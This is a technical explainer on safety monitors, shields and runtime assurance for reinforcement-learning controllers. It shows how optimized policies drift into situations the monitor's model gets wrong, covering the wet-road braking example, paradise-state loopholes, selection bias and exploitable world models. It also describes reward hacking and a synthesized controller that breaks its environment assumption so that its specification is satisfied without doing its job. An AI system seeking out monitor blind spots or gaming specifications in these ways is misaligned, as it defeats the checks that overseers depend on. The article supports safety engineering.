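# How Optimizing Policies Exploit Gaps in a Safety Monitor's Model of the Environment

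## Safety monitors and the models they rely on

A safety monitor checks what an automated agent is about to do and blocks or replaces any action it predicts to be dangerous. Engineers put monitors around controllers that are too complicated to verify directly, such as a neural network flying a drone, and sometimes around human pilots. Because it has to step in before harm occurs, a monitor predicts the effects of actions using a model, which describes the possible states of the agent and its surroundings and how actions change them. If the model is wrong about a situation, the monitor can allow an accident it was designed to prevent.

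Such errors matter more when a learning algorithm chooses the actions. The algorithm searches many ways of behaving for one that scores well, and a high-scoring one may lead to situations where the monitor's model is wrong. This can happen by chance or because training favoured behaviour that the monitor mistakenly permits.

### Policies and reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that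 state.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with a high expected return. The agent starts without the transition probabilities, tries actions, observes the states and rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards actions that have led to higher rewards.

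A car's policy might earn more reward the sooner the car arrives. Its state includes its position, its speed and the length of clear road ahead, and it can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The designer could penalize collisions, but that wouldn't guarantee safety, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review for *Communications of the ACM*. During exploration, the agent has to try actions before it has any information about where they lead, and even a fully trained agent may choose an unsafe one.

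So the designer adds a monitor that requires the car to always be able to stop within the clear road ahead. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. In the monitor's model, the car brakes at 8 m/s², so at 20 m/s (72 km/h) it needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. The monitor therefore lets the car drive at 20 m/s as long as at least 25 metres of road ahead are clear.

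### Shields

A shield is a monitor that a computer derives from a formal safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified model that merges many real states into one or leaves variables out. Simplification makes the calculation possible, since the shield has to account for every state in the model. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the destination because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. Even so, they say current methods can handle only billions of states, and real applications may need far more.

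The derivation treats safety as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and then the environment responds with the worst outcome that the abstraction allows. The game doesn't use probabilities, so a rare gust of wind counts as much as a common one. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. It then adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with an outcome in the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every outcome in the abstraction keeps the agent inside that region.

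On the drone's map, a cell next to a building can be dangerous even before the drone hits anything, because the wind can push it into the wall whether it heads north or east. Further passes of the algorithm find cells where the wind can force a crash two or three steps later. For the car, the same search marks a speed of 20 m/s with 24 metres of clear road as dangerous, since even full braking ends in a collision, but leaves 20 m/s with 26 metres in the winning region.

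Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield for a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and after each switch the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From that level, three seconds at full inflow with nobody drawing water add 6 litres and bring the tank to 99. The limit of 93 depends on the assumption that inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second. If the real inflow could reach 3, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 102.

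The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

Safety cannot always be guaranteed, since a drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. Probabilistic shields keep the transition probabilities and permit an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a limit ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that wind could push off course with a 5% chance in each grid cell. The shield used a horizon of 20 steps. With ε at 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. It flew between the buildings when ε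 was 0.03 or 0.05, staying slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did.

The shield evaluates each action afresh, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues describe a case where a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster and the rule allows a total risk of 10% over four steps. The shield permits the action each time, so an agent that takes it four times in a row runs a risk of about 34%. The model in this case is correct, so a broken safety rule does not by itself prove that the monitor's model was wrong.

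### The Simplex design

Aerospace and control engineers separately developed a similar arrangement, which they call runtime assurance. They pair an unverified controller with a monitor and a backup controller that they trust. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex is still used for learned controllers. For example, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) base the runtime layer of their proposal on it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

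Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the decision procedure. At each moment:

1. The advanced controller proposes a control input.
2. The decision module uses the model to compute the state that this input would produce next.
3. It simulates the backup controller taking over from that state.
4. If the simulated recovery breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill, the proposed input goes through.
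5. Otherwise the backup controller takes over now, while recovery is still possible.

Where engineers have worked out the set of recoverable states in advance, the module skips the simulation and looks up whether the next state is in that set. Both methods test whether the system can still recover. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but it is certain to.

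The decision module has to predict both the immediate effect of the proposed input and the whole course of the backup manoeuvre. In the running example, the car's backup is full braking, and the simulated recovery takes 25 metres.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters works in this way, with a human as the advanced controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It predicts how the aircraft would respond during a recovery and triggers when that path would come within a set buffer of the terrain on a stored map. The buffer cannot be very large, because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly. The designers counted a recovery as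 nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Intervening this late leaves little room for error in the system's predictions.

### Safety filters

Control theorists put the monitor's judgement into a single number. In their account, a safety filter consists of a fallback policy, a monitor that scores the situation, and an intervention scheme that changes the proposed action when the score is too low. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, build the score from a margin l(x), typically the distance between state x and the nearest failure, with a negative sign once failure has occurred. The safety value is then

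V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of controlling the system from now on, of the minimum of l along the resulting path.

V is the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if the best possible driver took over at state x. The driver can avoid failure exactly when V is zero or more. For the car at speed v with d metres of clear road, the best driver brakes fully, with deceleration a, so V = d − v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with 40 metres of clear road and braking at 8 m/s², V is 40 − 25 = 15 metres.

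A switching filter computes V for the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V stays at or above the threshold, usually zero or slightly more, the action passes unchanged; otherwise the fallback policy acts. Filters based on control barrier functions intervene more gently. They limit how fast the margin may shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the margin does. At each moment they choose the permitted control closest to the one the policy proposed. Wang and colleagues note that switching can make the motion jerky when a policy keeps pushing against the boundary, which the gentler correction avoids. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering* (2026) is very close to the running example. It tracks the room the vehicle would have left if it started braking now, and blends braking into the policy's command when that room falls below a threshold.

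V depends entirely on the model of the dynamics, because it describes paths that nobody has driven yet. For simple vehicles, engineers write that model as equations. For robots that steer by camera, some recent filters, such as those in *When World Models Lie* (2026), compute V inside a learned model instead. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same three-part design to generative AI agents, on the grounds that existing guardrails for language models typically detect a bad output without specifying what to do instead.

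### The form of the guarantee

Shields with absolute guarantees, Simplex systems and safety filters all come with theorems, and the theorems share a form. If the real environment never does anything that the model rules out, and if the system starts in a state from which the model shows a way to stay safe, then the safety rule holds for every policy. (For a probabilistic shield, the model's probabilities have to be right as well, or err on the side of caution.)

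The assurance is appealing because it holds "for every policy". Hobbs and colleagues stress that it does not depend on which controller proposes the actions, so nobody has to analyse the neural network. If the first condition is true, a heavily optimized policy is no more able to break the rule than a random one, so all the difficulty lies in ensuring that the condition holds.

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. Hobbs and colleagues call guarantees invalid once the real system deviates significantly from its model. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game they use to construct a shield. Whenever the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game enters a "paradise state", which counts as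 a permanent win for the agent. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the algorithm does not handle the others. Their proof accordingly shows that the safety rule can fail only after the environment has departed from the abstraction, and it does not cover what happens after that.

The condition requires the monitor's model to include everything that does happen in reality. A model can fall short in several ways, from a missing variable to a sensor that misreads the scene. The guarantee still holds if the model also allows things that never happen, but this reduces performance because the monitor then blocks actions that would have been fine. The condition also covers timing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays among the things a working filter needs.

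### The wet road

Suppose now that the car can choose between two roads to its destination, one dry and one with a wet stretch where it can brake at only 4 m/s². The monitor's model has no variable for the condition of the road surface and assumes 8 m/s² everywhere. At 20 m/s, the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop on the wet stretch, twice the 25 metres the monitor calculates. The doubling is realistic, since *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of Britain's official Highway Code, puts stopping distances in the wet at at least double those on dry roads.

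On the wet stretch, with 40 metres of clear road ahead, the filter computes a margin of 15 metres. The true margin is 40 − 50 = −10 metres. If a broken-down lorry stands at the end of those 40 metres, the monitor waits until 25 metres remain and then brakes as hard as it can. The car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. A shield or a Simplex module would do no better with the same model, and no component has malfunctioned in any of the three designs. The shield's abstraction includes no outcome in which a fully braking car travels more than 25 metres, and the Simplex module's simulated recovery also stops the car within that distance.

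The designer could have assumed braking at 4 m/s² on every road. The guarantee would then cover both routes, but the car would have to drive more slowly than necessary in the dry. With 40 metres of clear road, it could go no faster than about 18 m/s, although 25 m/s would be safe on good tarmac.

Suppose the wet road is also faster. The policy earns more reward for arriving sooner, so training will tend to steer it onto the wet road, where the monitor is wrong. This would happen even if the road were faster only because it is shorter, and the monitor's error added nothing to the policy's reward.

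## How a monitor's model can be wrong

The monitor fails on the wet road because braking there has an outcome that its model does not contain. A model is a sound abstraction if every transition that can happen in reality has a counterpart in the model. Such a model may still contain extra outcomes that make it too pessimistic, which reduces performance but not safety.

### The formal condition

Control theorists express soundness as a simulation relation between two systems, the real one and the model. Let H be the map that assigns to each real state x the model state standing for it. Let δ(x, u) be the set of real states that can follow when the agent takes action u in x, and δ_M(H(x), u) the set of model states that the model allows to follow. In the compact version that *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives, two things must hold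 for every real state x and every action u that the model offers in H(x):

1. u is also available in x.
2. H(δ(x, u)) ⊆ δ_M(H(x), u).

The second line means that the model's predictions include the counterpart of every state that could really come next. This is enough for a shield's guarantee to hold in the real environment. The shield permits an action only if all the predicted states lie in the winning region, so the counterpart of the real next state must lie there too. The same argument applies at the next step.

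Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) introduced this version of the condition in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. It is a special case of the alternating simulation relation. According to *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024), the general relation guarantees that any controller for the abstraction can be turned into one for the real system. The special case is easier to implement because the controller needs only the model state H(x), whereas the general relation can require the exact real state and a copy of the whole abstraction inside the controller.

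For Markov decision processes the condition is shorter still. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, write P for the real transition probabilities and P′ for the model's, and require that

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⟹ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

Only whether a transition is possible matters here, not how likely it is. They prove that a shield computed from P′ to avoid certain states also works under P if every transition possible under P is also possible under P′. (The sentence introducing their theorem reverses this condition, but the formula is correct.) If the rule also requires the agent to eventually reach a goal, the model and reality must allow exactly the same transitions, because a model with a nonexistent path to the goal could present a dead end as a way there. Extra transitions in the model are therefore harmless only for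 rules about what must never happen.

In continuous settings, the model predicts a region instead of a list of states. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) requires this worst-case region to contain every possible real outcome. The researchers built the regions by hand for ten control problems, enclosing curves such as sines between straight segments above and below. They also warn that users who specify the environment badly may wrongly believe they have a guarantee.

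### Checking the braking car

The car's real state consists of its speed, the clear distance ahead and the road surface. The monitor's model keeps only the speed and the distance, so H drops the surface. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 metres clear brakes fully for half a second. On a dry road it slows to 16 m/s and covers 9 metres, which leaves 31. On a wet road it slows only to 18 m/s and has 30.5 metres left. For the state (20, 40), the model predicts only the dry outcome, (16, 31). It is unsound because it omits the wet outcome, (18, 30.5).

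The designer can repair the model by including every deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s². The predictions then run from (16, 31) to (18, 30.5) and cover both roads. The monitor must allow for the worst prediction, so it requires 50 metres at 20 m/s everywhere. The condition would fail again on ice, where a car brakes at less than 4 m/s², because soundness always depends on which situations the designer thought to include.

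A model with the single value 4 m/s² technically fails the test on the dry road because it never predicts (16, 31). It is still safe, because a car that brakes harder than predicted ends up with more room. Engineers often use shortcuts of this kind. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields for a driving simulator from a model that overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking. But which direction is cautious depends on the manoeuvre. Overestimating acceleration is cautious for a car that has to stop before a junction, but optimistic for one that has to clear the junction before a lorry arrives. In the paper's pedestrian tests, rounding errors also occasionally led to states in which the shield had no safe action available, although the car never broke the safety rule.

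### States the model cannot tell apart

Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is safe in most situations but not during a gas leak. A model with no variable for gas represents both situations as the same state. Leaving out a variable always merges states that differ only in that variable, so it can merge safe states with unsafe ones, as can coarse rounding.

A model that merges states can still be sound. If the designer gives the merged state every outcome that any of its members can have, the model is sound but performance suffers, because the monitor forbids the light switch in every room, whether or not the room has a leak. If the designer gives it only the outcomes of the typical room, the monitor permits the switch even in a room with a leak, where it can cause an explosion. The wet road is an error of the second kind.

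An algorithm that learns a monitor's model can merge states that should stay separate. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn the shield's model from the agent's experience during training. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the data contain a counterexample, so it can merge states wrongly early in training, when data are scarce. Their version merges states only when a long enough stretch of shared behaviour supports it. Even so, in a grid world with two robots, controllers trained with the shield avoided undesired events in 73% of test runs, against 80% for controllers trained without one, and earned less reward. Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked useful exploration by treating harmless actions as similar to harmful ones.

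A monitor can also be wrong about which state the system is in, even if all its transitions are correct. If the car's distance sensor reads 2 metres too long, the obstacle is only 23 metres away when the monitor brakes at a reading of 25 metres, and the car hits it at nearly 6 m/s. Reissig and colleagues handle sensor error by matching each real state to several model states, one for each reading the sensor might give, and requiring the condition to hold for all of them. Carr and colleagues' shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done, and permits an action only if it is safe from all of them. Both methods remain sound as long as the real error stays within the assumed range, but they reduce performance somewhat.

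### Measuring the overlap in a learned model

An engineer can inspect which states share a cell in a hand-written abstraction, but cannot do the same with a learned world model. In a learned model, a neural network called an encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent, and a safety filter that works on the latent cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to use logged data to measure the damage this loss causes.

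Logged transitions with similar latents and similar actions are grouped into cells, and each transition is labeled as safe or as a hazard. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least that share of the safe transitions.

In the experiment, a planner steers a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze. The maze contains one randomly placed block, which the camera captures but the ball's position and speed readings do not include. Each action consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes whenever the filter refuses an action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while slowing down afterward. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the transitions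 were hazards.

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders. The first belonged to the planner's world model and was not trained on safety labels. The second had the same architecture but was also trained on safety labels. The third was a separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels. They trained the same small classifier on top of each encoder and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

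| | Planner's encoder | Encoder trained jointly on safety | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs sharing a cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

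The planner's encoder retained no information about the block. The filter using that encoder treated both scenes in every pair the same way, rejecting both in 484 pairs and accepting both, including the one with the hazard, in 116. With a filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%.

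The overlap figures depend on the number of latent cells. With twice as many cells, the planner's encoder scores 84–86% and the separate one 37%, but the separate encoder's ranking was the same at every resolution tried. The trained classifiers can also make distinctions within a cell, which is why they reject far fewer safe actions than one would expect from the overlap alone. All of these results come from one maze and one world model.

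The gap between 1.8% and 15.3% is the most important result in the table for a policy under optimization. The filter on the planner's latent met its overall target but missed almost one in six of the hazards that the block caused. The 2% target applies to hazards drawn in the same way as the calibration data, which came from random actions. A policy that repeatedly passed the block would meet a different mix of hazards, so the 2% figure would no longer describe its risk. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's own proposals for future work.

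### Errors in how the model changes state

A wrong parameter breaks soundness if it makes the model too optimistic, as the braking figure does on the wet road. Otherwise it only reduces performance. A wrong probability matters only to a probabilistic shield. If the model gives a gust a 5% probability but it occurs 10% of the time, the shield underestimates the risk. Designers therefore use statistical bounds on transition probabilities instead of point estimates.

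If a model omits an event entirely, such as a tyre bursting under braking, it is unsound by definition. This won't necessarily cause an accident, because the missing event may lead to a harmless state, but the safety proof no longer applies to the system.

Timing errors are easier to overlook. Suppose the car's distance readings arrive half a second late. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 metres during the delay, so when the reading falls to 25 metres, only 15 remain. The monitor brakes, but the car still hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. The shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from the last known state, work out every state the system could have reached since, and permit an action only if it is safe from all of them. This restores soundness for delays up to an assumed maximum but reduces performance. In a grid game where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, the average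 score fell from 42.5 with no delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per run.

A model can also miss events because of the length of its time step. If it checks for collisions only at the end of each step, it misses any that happen in between. Mootz and colleagues had a similar problem in the maze study. Their training labels counted contacts only during the braking after the five pushes, not during the pushes themselves. They corrected the labels for the evaluation. Steps can also be too short for the grid. With half-second steps and 2-metre cells, a car at 1 m/s moves half a metre per step, so a model that rounds its position to the nearest cell after each step always keeps it in the same cell.

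Other agents cause a gap when the model treats them as passive. A monitor that represents a pedestrian at the kerb as a fixed obstacle has no transition in which the pedestrian steps out. The usual remedy is to treat other agents as adversaries. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the other car at a junction brake or accelerate at will, and let pedestrians move a metre in any direction every half second. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that worst-case modelling also lets the learner concentrate on its task instead of discovering by trial and error how to avoid other agents. The worst case still depends on an assumed maximum speed, which for these pedestrians is 2 m/s, and people can run faster than that.

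### The paradise state

Every abstraction leaves something out, so a shield's designer has to decide how the algorithm should treat behaviour that the abstraction excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues send all of it to the paradise state, where the agent has permanently won.

This follows the standard form of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. The specification is an implication, "assumptions → guarantees", which is true whenever the assumptions are false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out that synthesis treats only one of the four possible combinations as a failure, the one where the assumptions hold and the controller breaks a guarantee.

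Without the convention, there may be no shield to build. If the environment in the water-tank game could add any amount of water at any time, no valve setting would be safe and the winning region would be empty. The convention also keeps interference low. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield disables an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation. A shield that also guarded against behaviour the abstraction excludes would block actions that are safe within it.

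The drawback is that the construction, taken literally, removes all restrictions once the environment has contradicted the model. The shield permits any action that leads to a winning state, and every action from the paradise state does. If the tank's level rises by 3 litres in a second, the shield permits opening the valve at 99 litres from then on. The wet road is worse because the surface affects only braking, so nothing contradicts the model until the first moments of an emergency stop. The shield would then let the policy release the brake. A sensible implementation would raise an alarm or keep braking, but its designers would have to add that behaviour because the synthesis does not produce it.

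Bloem and colleagues describe the same problem with an air-traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more aircraft arrive, the algorithm may treat the game as won and stop serving any of them. Bloem and colleagues review several remedies, including controllers that tolerate a limited number of broken assumptions between periods of recovery, and find that none meets all of their goals.

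A controller can also break the assumption itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win provided no player gets injured, and who then injures a player. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, got such a strategy from an existing synthesis tool, slugs. They asked it to control a robot that must keep visiting two corners of a six-cell maze, which it shares with a second robot. The task would be impossible if the second robot could park in the narrow passage forever, so the specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting two corners of its own. In the tool's solution, the controlled robot moves onto one of the second robot's corners, or into the passage, and stays there. The second robot can then no longer complete its rounds, which makes the assumption false, so the specification is satisfied even though the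 controlled robot has stopped doing its job. Majumdar and colleagues rule this out by requiring the controller to always leave the second robot able to fulfil the assumption.

Slugs found the loophole because the specification rewarded it. A reinforcement learning policy earns nothing for reaching the paradise state and may have no information about the shield's game. But its actions still affect whether the environment stays within the abstraction. For example, it can drive onto the wet road or stay off it. The shield permits both truly safe actions and actions whose danger lies outside the abstraction, so the choice between them depends on reward alone.

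## What it means for a policy to exploit a model

A car can end up on the wet road by chance. If one road in ten is wet and the car picks its roads at random, about a tenth of its trips run into the monitor's error, however long it drives. If the wet road is quicker, training for reward can raise that share to all of its trips.

On the wet road, the monitor's error adds nothing to the reward, but in other cases an error in the model raises it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans its way through a maze using a learned model. The model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, so a search for the shortest route picks that path because of the mistake. The paper also counts as exploitation an accident in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it and missing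 from its model. That looks more like an error met by chance, since no search had favoured driving with someone under the car.

In the broad sense, a policy exploits a model when it scores well under that model, or a monitor permits its actions, because the model is wrong about the situations the policy reaches. The policy doesn't have to intend this. It also doesn't have to target the model's errors, in the sense that its behaviour would change if the errors were somewhere else.

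### The selection effect

Search can find a monitor's errors even when they are purely random. Suppose a planner has several plans to choose from, and each carries a true accident risk of 10%. The monitor estimates the risk of every plan. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The planner keeps the plan with the lowest rating. On average that rating is

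10 − 2·m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Plans considered | Average rating of the plan kept | Its true risk | Chance that some plan rates below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 10% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 10% | almost certain |

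The monitor is equally accurate in every row. A designer who tested it on randomly chosen plans would find no bias, but when one plan is selected from 10,000, the monitor understates that plan's risk by a factor of four.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. According to a 2007 correction, it is 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, not 0.22 as the original paper reported, and 0.07 when they are three apart.

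It is still reasonable to pick the best-rated option. As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the problem is the estimate of what that option is worth. If the true risks in the example also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 points around 10%, the safest-rated of 100 plans would have an average rating of 2.9% and a true risk of about 6.5%, so choosing by rating would have made the system safer, but not nearly as safe as the monitor reported.

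The planner makes worse choices when the monitor is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 100 familiar plans each have a true risk of 10%, and the monitor rates them with typical errors of 1 percentage point. Ten unfamiliar plans each have a true risk of 12%, and the typical error is 4 points. The lowest rating averages about 7.5% among the familiar plans and 5.8% among the unfamiliar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan about three times in four, although the unfamiliar plans are all more dangerous.

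Learned models tend to have uneven errors of this kind because they are least reliable where training data are sparse. According to the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a policy optimized under such a model can reach states and actions outside the data, where the model wrongly predicts outcomes that lead to higher returns. Average accuracy on the original data is then a poor guide to the model's accuracy under that policy, as with the filter in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

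The figures in the table also depend on the errors being independent. If the monitor underestimates every plan's risk by the same amount, a longer search gains nothing from the error, because the error doesn't change how the plans rank. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the selection bias is half as large, and the safest-rated of 100 plans averages 7.5% instead of 5.0%. Errors from one wrong constant, such as a braking figure, are therefore less open to this kind of selection than scattered errors in a neural network, though they can be dangerous for every plan at once.

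A monitor that approves plans using a fixed threshold produces a similar bias, even if nobody ranks the plans. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. If the monitor in the example permits every plan rated below 8%, it permits about 16% of all plans. Their ratings average 7.0%, but each has a true risk of 10%.

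The effect also turns up in reinforcement learning with a cost limit. These algorithms learn an estimate Q of the future cost of each action, such as the number of collisions, and when the estimate exceeds the limit they shift the policy towards actions with lower estimates. If ε is an error that averages zero, then

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q,

so the minimum of the noisy estimates tends to be too low. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared one common method's estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The method severely underestimated costs on both example tasks and often broke the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two other methods, using 1,000 episodes to measure the true cost. In their explanation,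 actions with high rewards and underestimated costs pass for safe, so the policy selects them. The learning rule then carries the low estimates back to earlier states, where they make further unsafe actions look acceptable. Neither study involved a separate monitor, but the inequality applies to any risk estimate that a policy is optimized against.

### A definition in terms of rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proposes a formal definition. Let T and T′ be two transition models for the same task, with the same states, actions and rewards. Write J_T(π) for the expected return of policy π if the world behaves as T predicts. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

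J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

π is strictly better than π′ under T but strictly worse under T′. If T is reality and a planner uses T′ as its model, the planner will prefer π′ even though π would do better.

Suppose the wet road earns the car 10 points, the dry road earns 8, and a crash loses 100. The monitor's model predicts no crashes, so it assigns the roads 10 and 8 points. If the car actually crashes on 5% of its trips along the wet road, that road is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. The model ranks the wet road higher even though the dry road is worth more, so the pair is exploitable. With a crash rate of 1%, the wet road would be worth 9 points, and the model would rank the roads correctly despite predicting no crashes.

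### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

According to the main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, two transition models are exploitable if neither is trivial, they are not equivalent, and the policy set contains an open subset. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The theorem covers policies that choose each action with some probability, in environments with finitely many states and actions.

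Suppose one action probability controls how often the car takes the wet road and another controls how often it overtakes. Near the current policy, taking the wet road one percentage point more often adds 2 units of return in the model and 1 in reality, while overtaking one point more often adds 1 unit in both. Increasing either probability alone therefore raises return in both the model and reality. But if the car takes the wet road 1 point more often and overtakes 1.5 points less often, its return rises by 0.5 in the model and falls by 0.5 in reality. To prevent such reversals, the model has to get every trade-off between action probabilities right, as well as which individual changes raise return.

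The return has a gradient at each policy, an arrow that points in the direction of steepest improvement. If the two models' arrows point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. Otherwise, the arrows point the same way wherever both exist. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for functions of this kind, agreement in one small region forces agreement everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem assumes they do not.

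Reversals can also occur among the good policies that training might produce, because the set of near-optimal policies also contains an open subset. If the best possible return is 10 and the designer considers only policies that score above 9.9, a policy that scores 9.95 stays in the set when all its action probabilities change slightly. The same is true of near-deterministic policies. If a policy must choose its most likely action at least 99% of the time, the probability of that action in each state can still be anywhere between 99% and 100%.

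### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, where the designer's reward is wrong but the model of the world may be perfect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because although it gives nothing for the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the robot's eight possible choices of rooms.

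Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards. Their proof relies on the return being linear in the reward. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the same proof does not work for models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works with the return directly and proves both theorems with one argument.

The same paper shows that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. Given two policies that the model ranks wrongly, the new reward for each combination of state and action is how often the wrongly preferred policy visits it in reality, minus how often the other policy does. In the car's case, this reward is positive for driving on the wet road and negative for driving on the dry one. It ranks the two policies as the faulty model did, even when the environment is described correctly. The construction has little practical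 use, because one must know the exploiting pair before defining the reward, and the new reward may rank other policies differently from the model.

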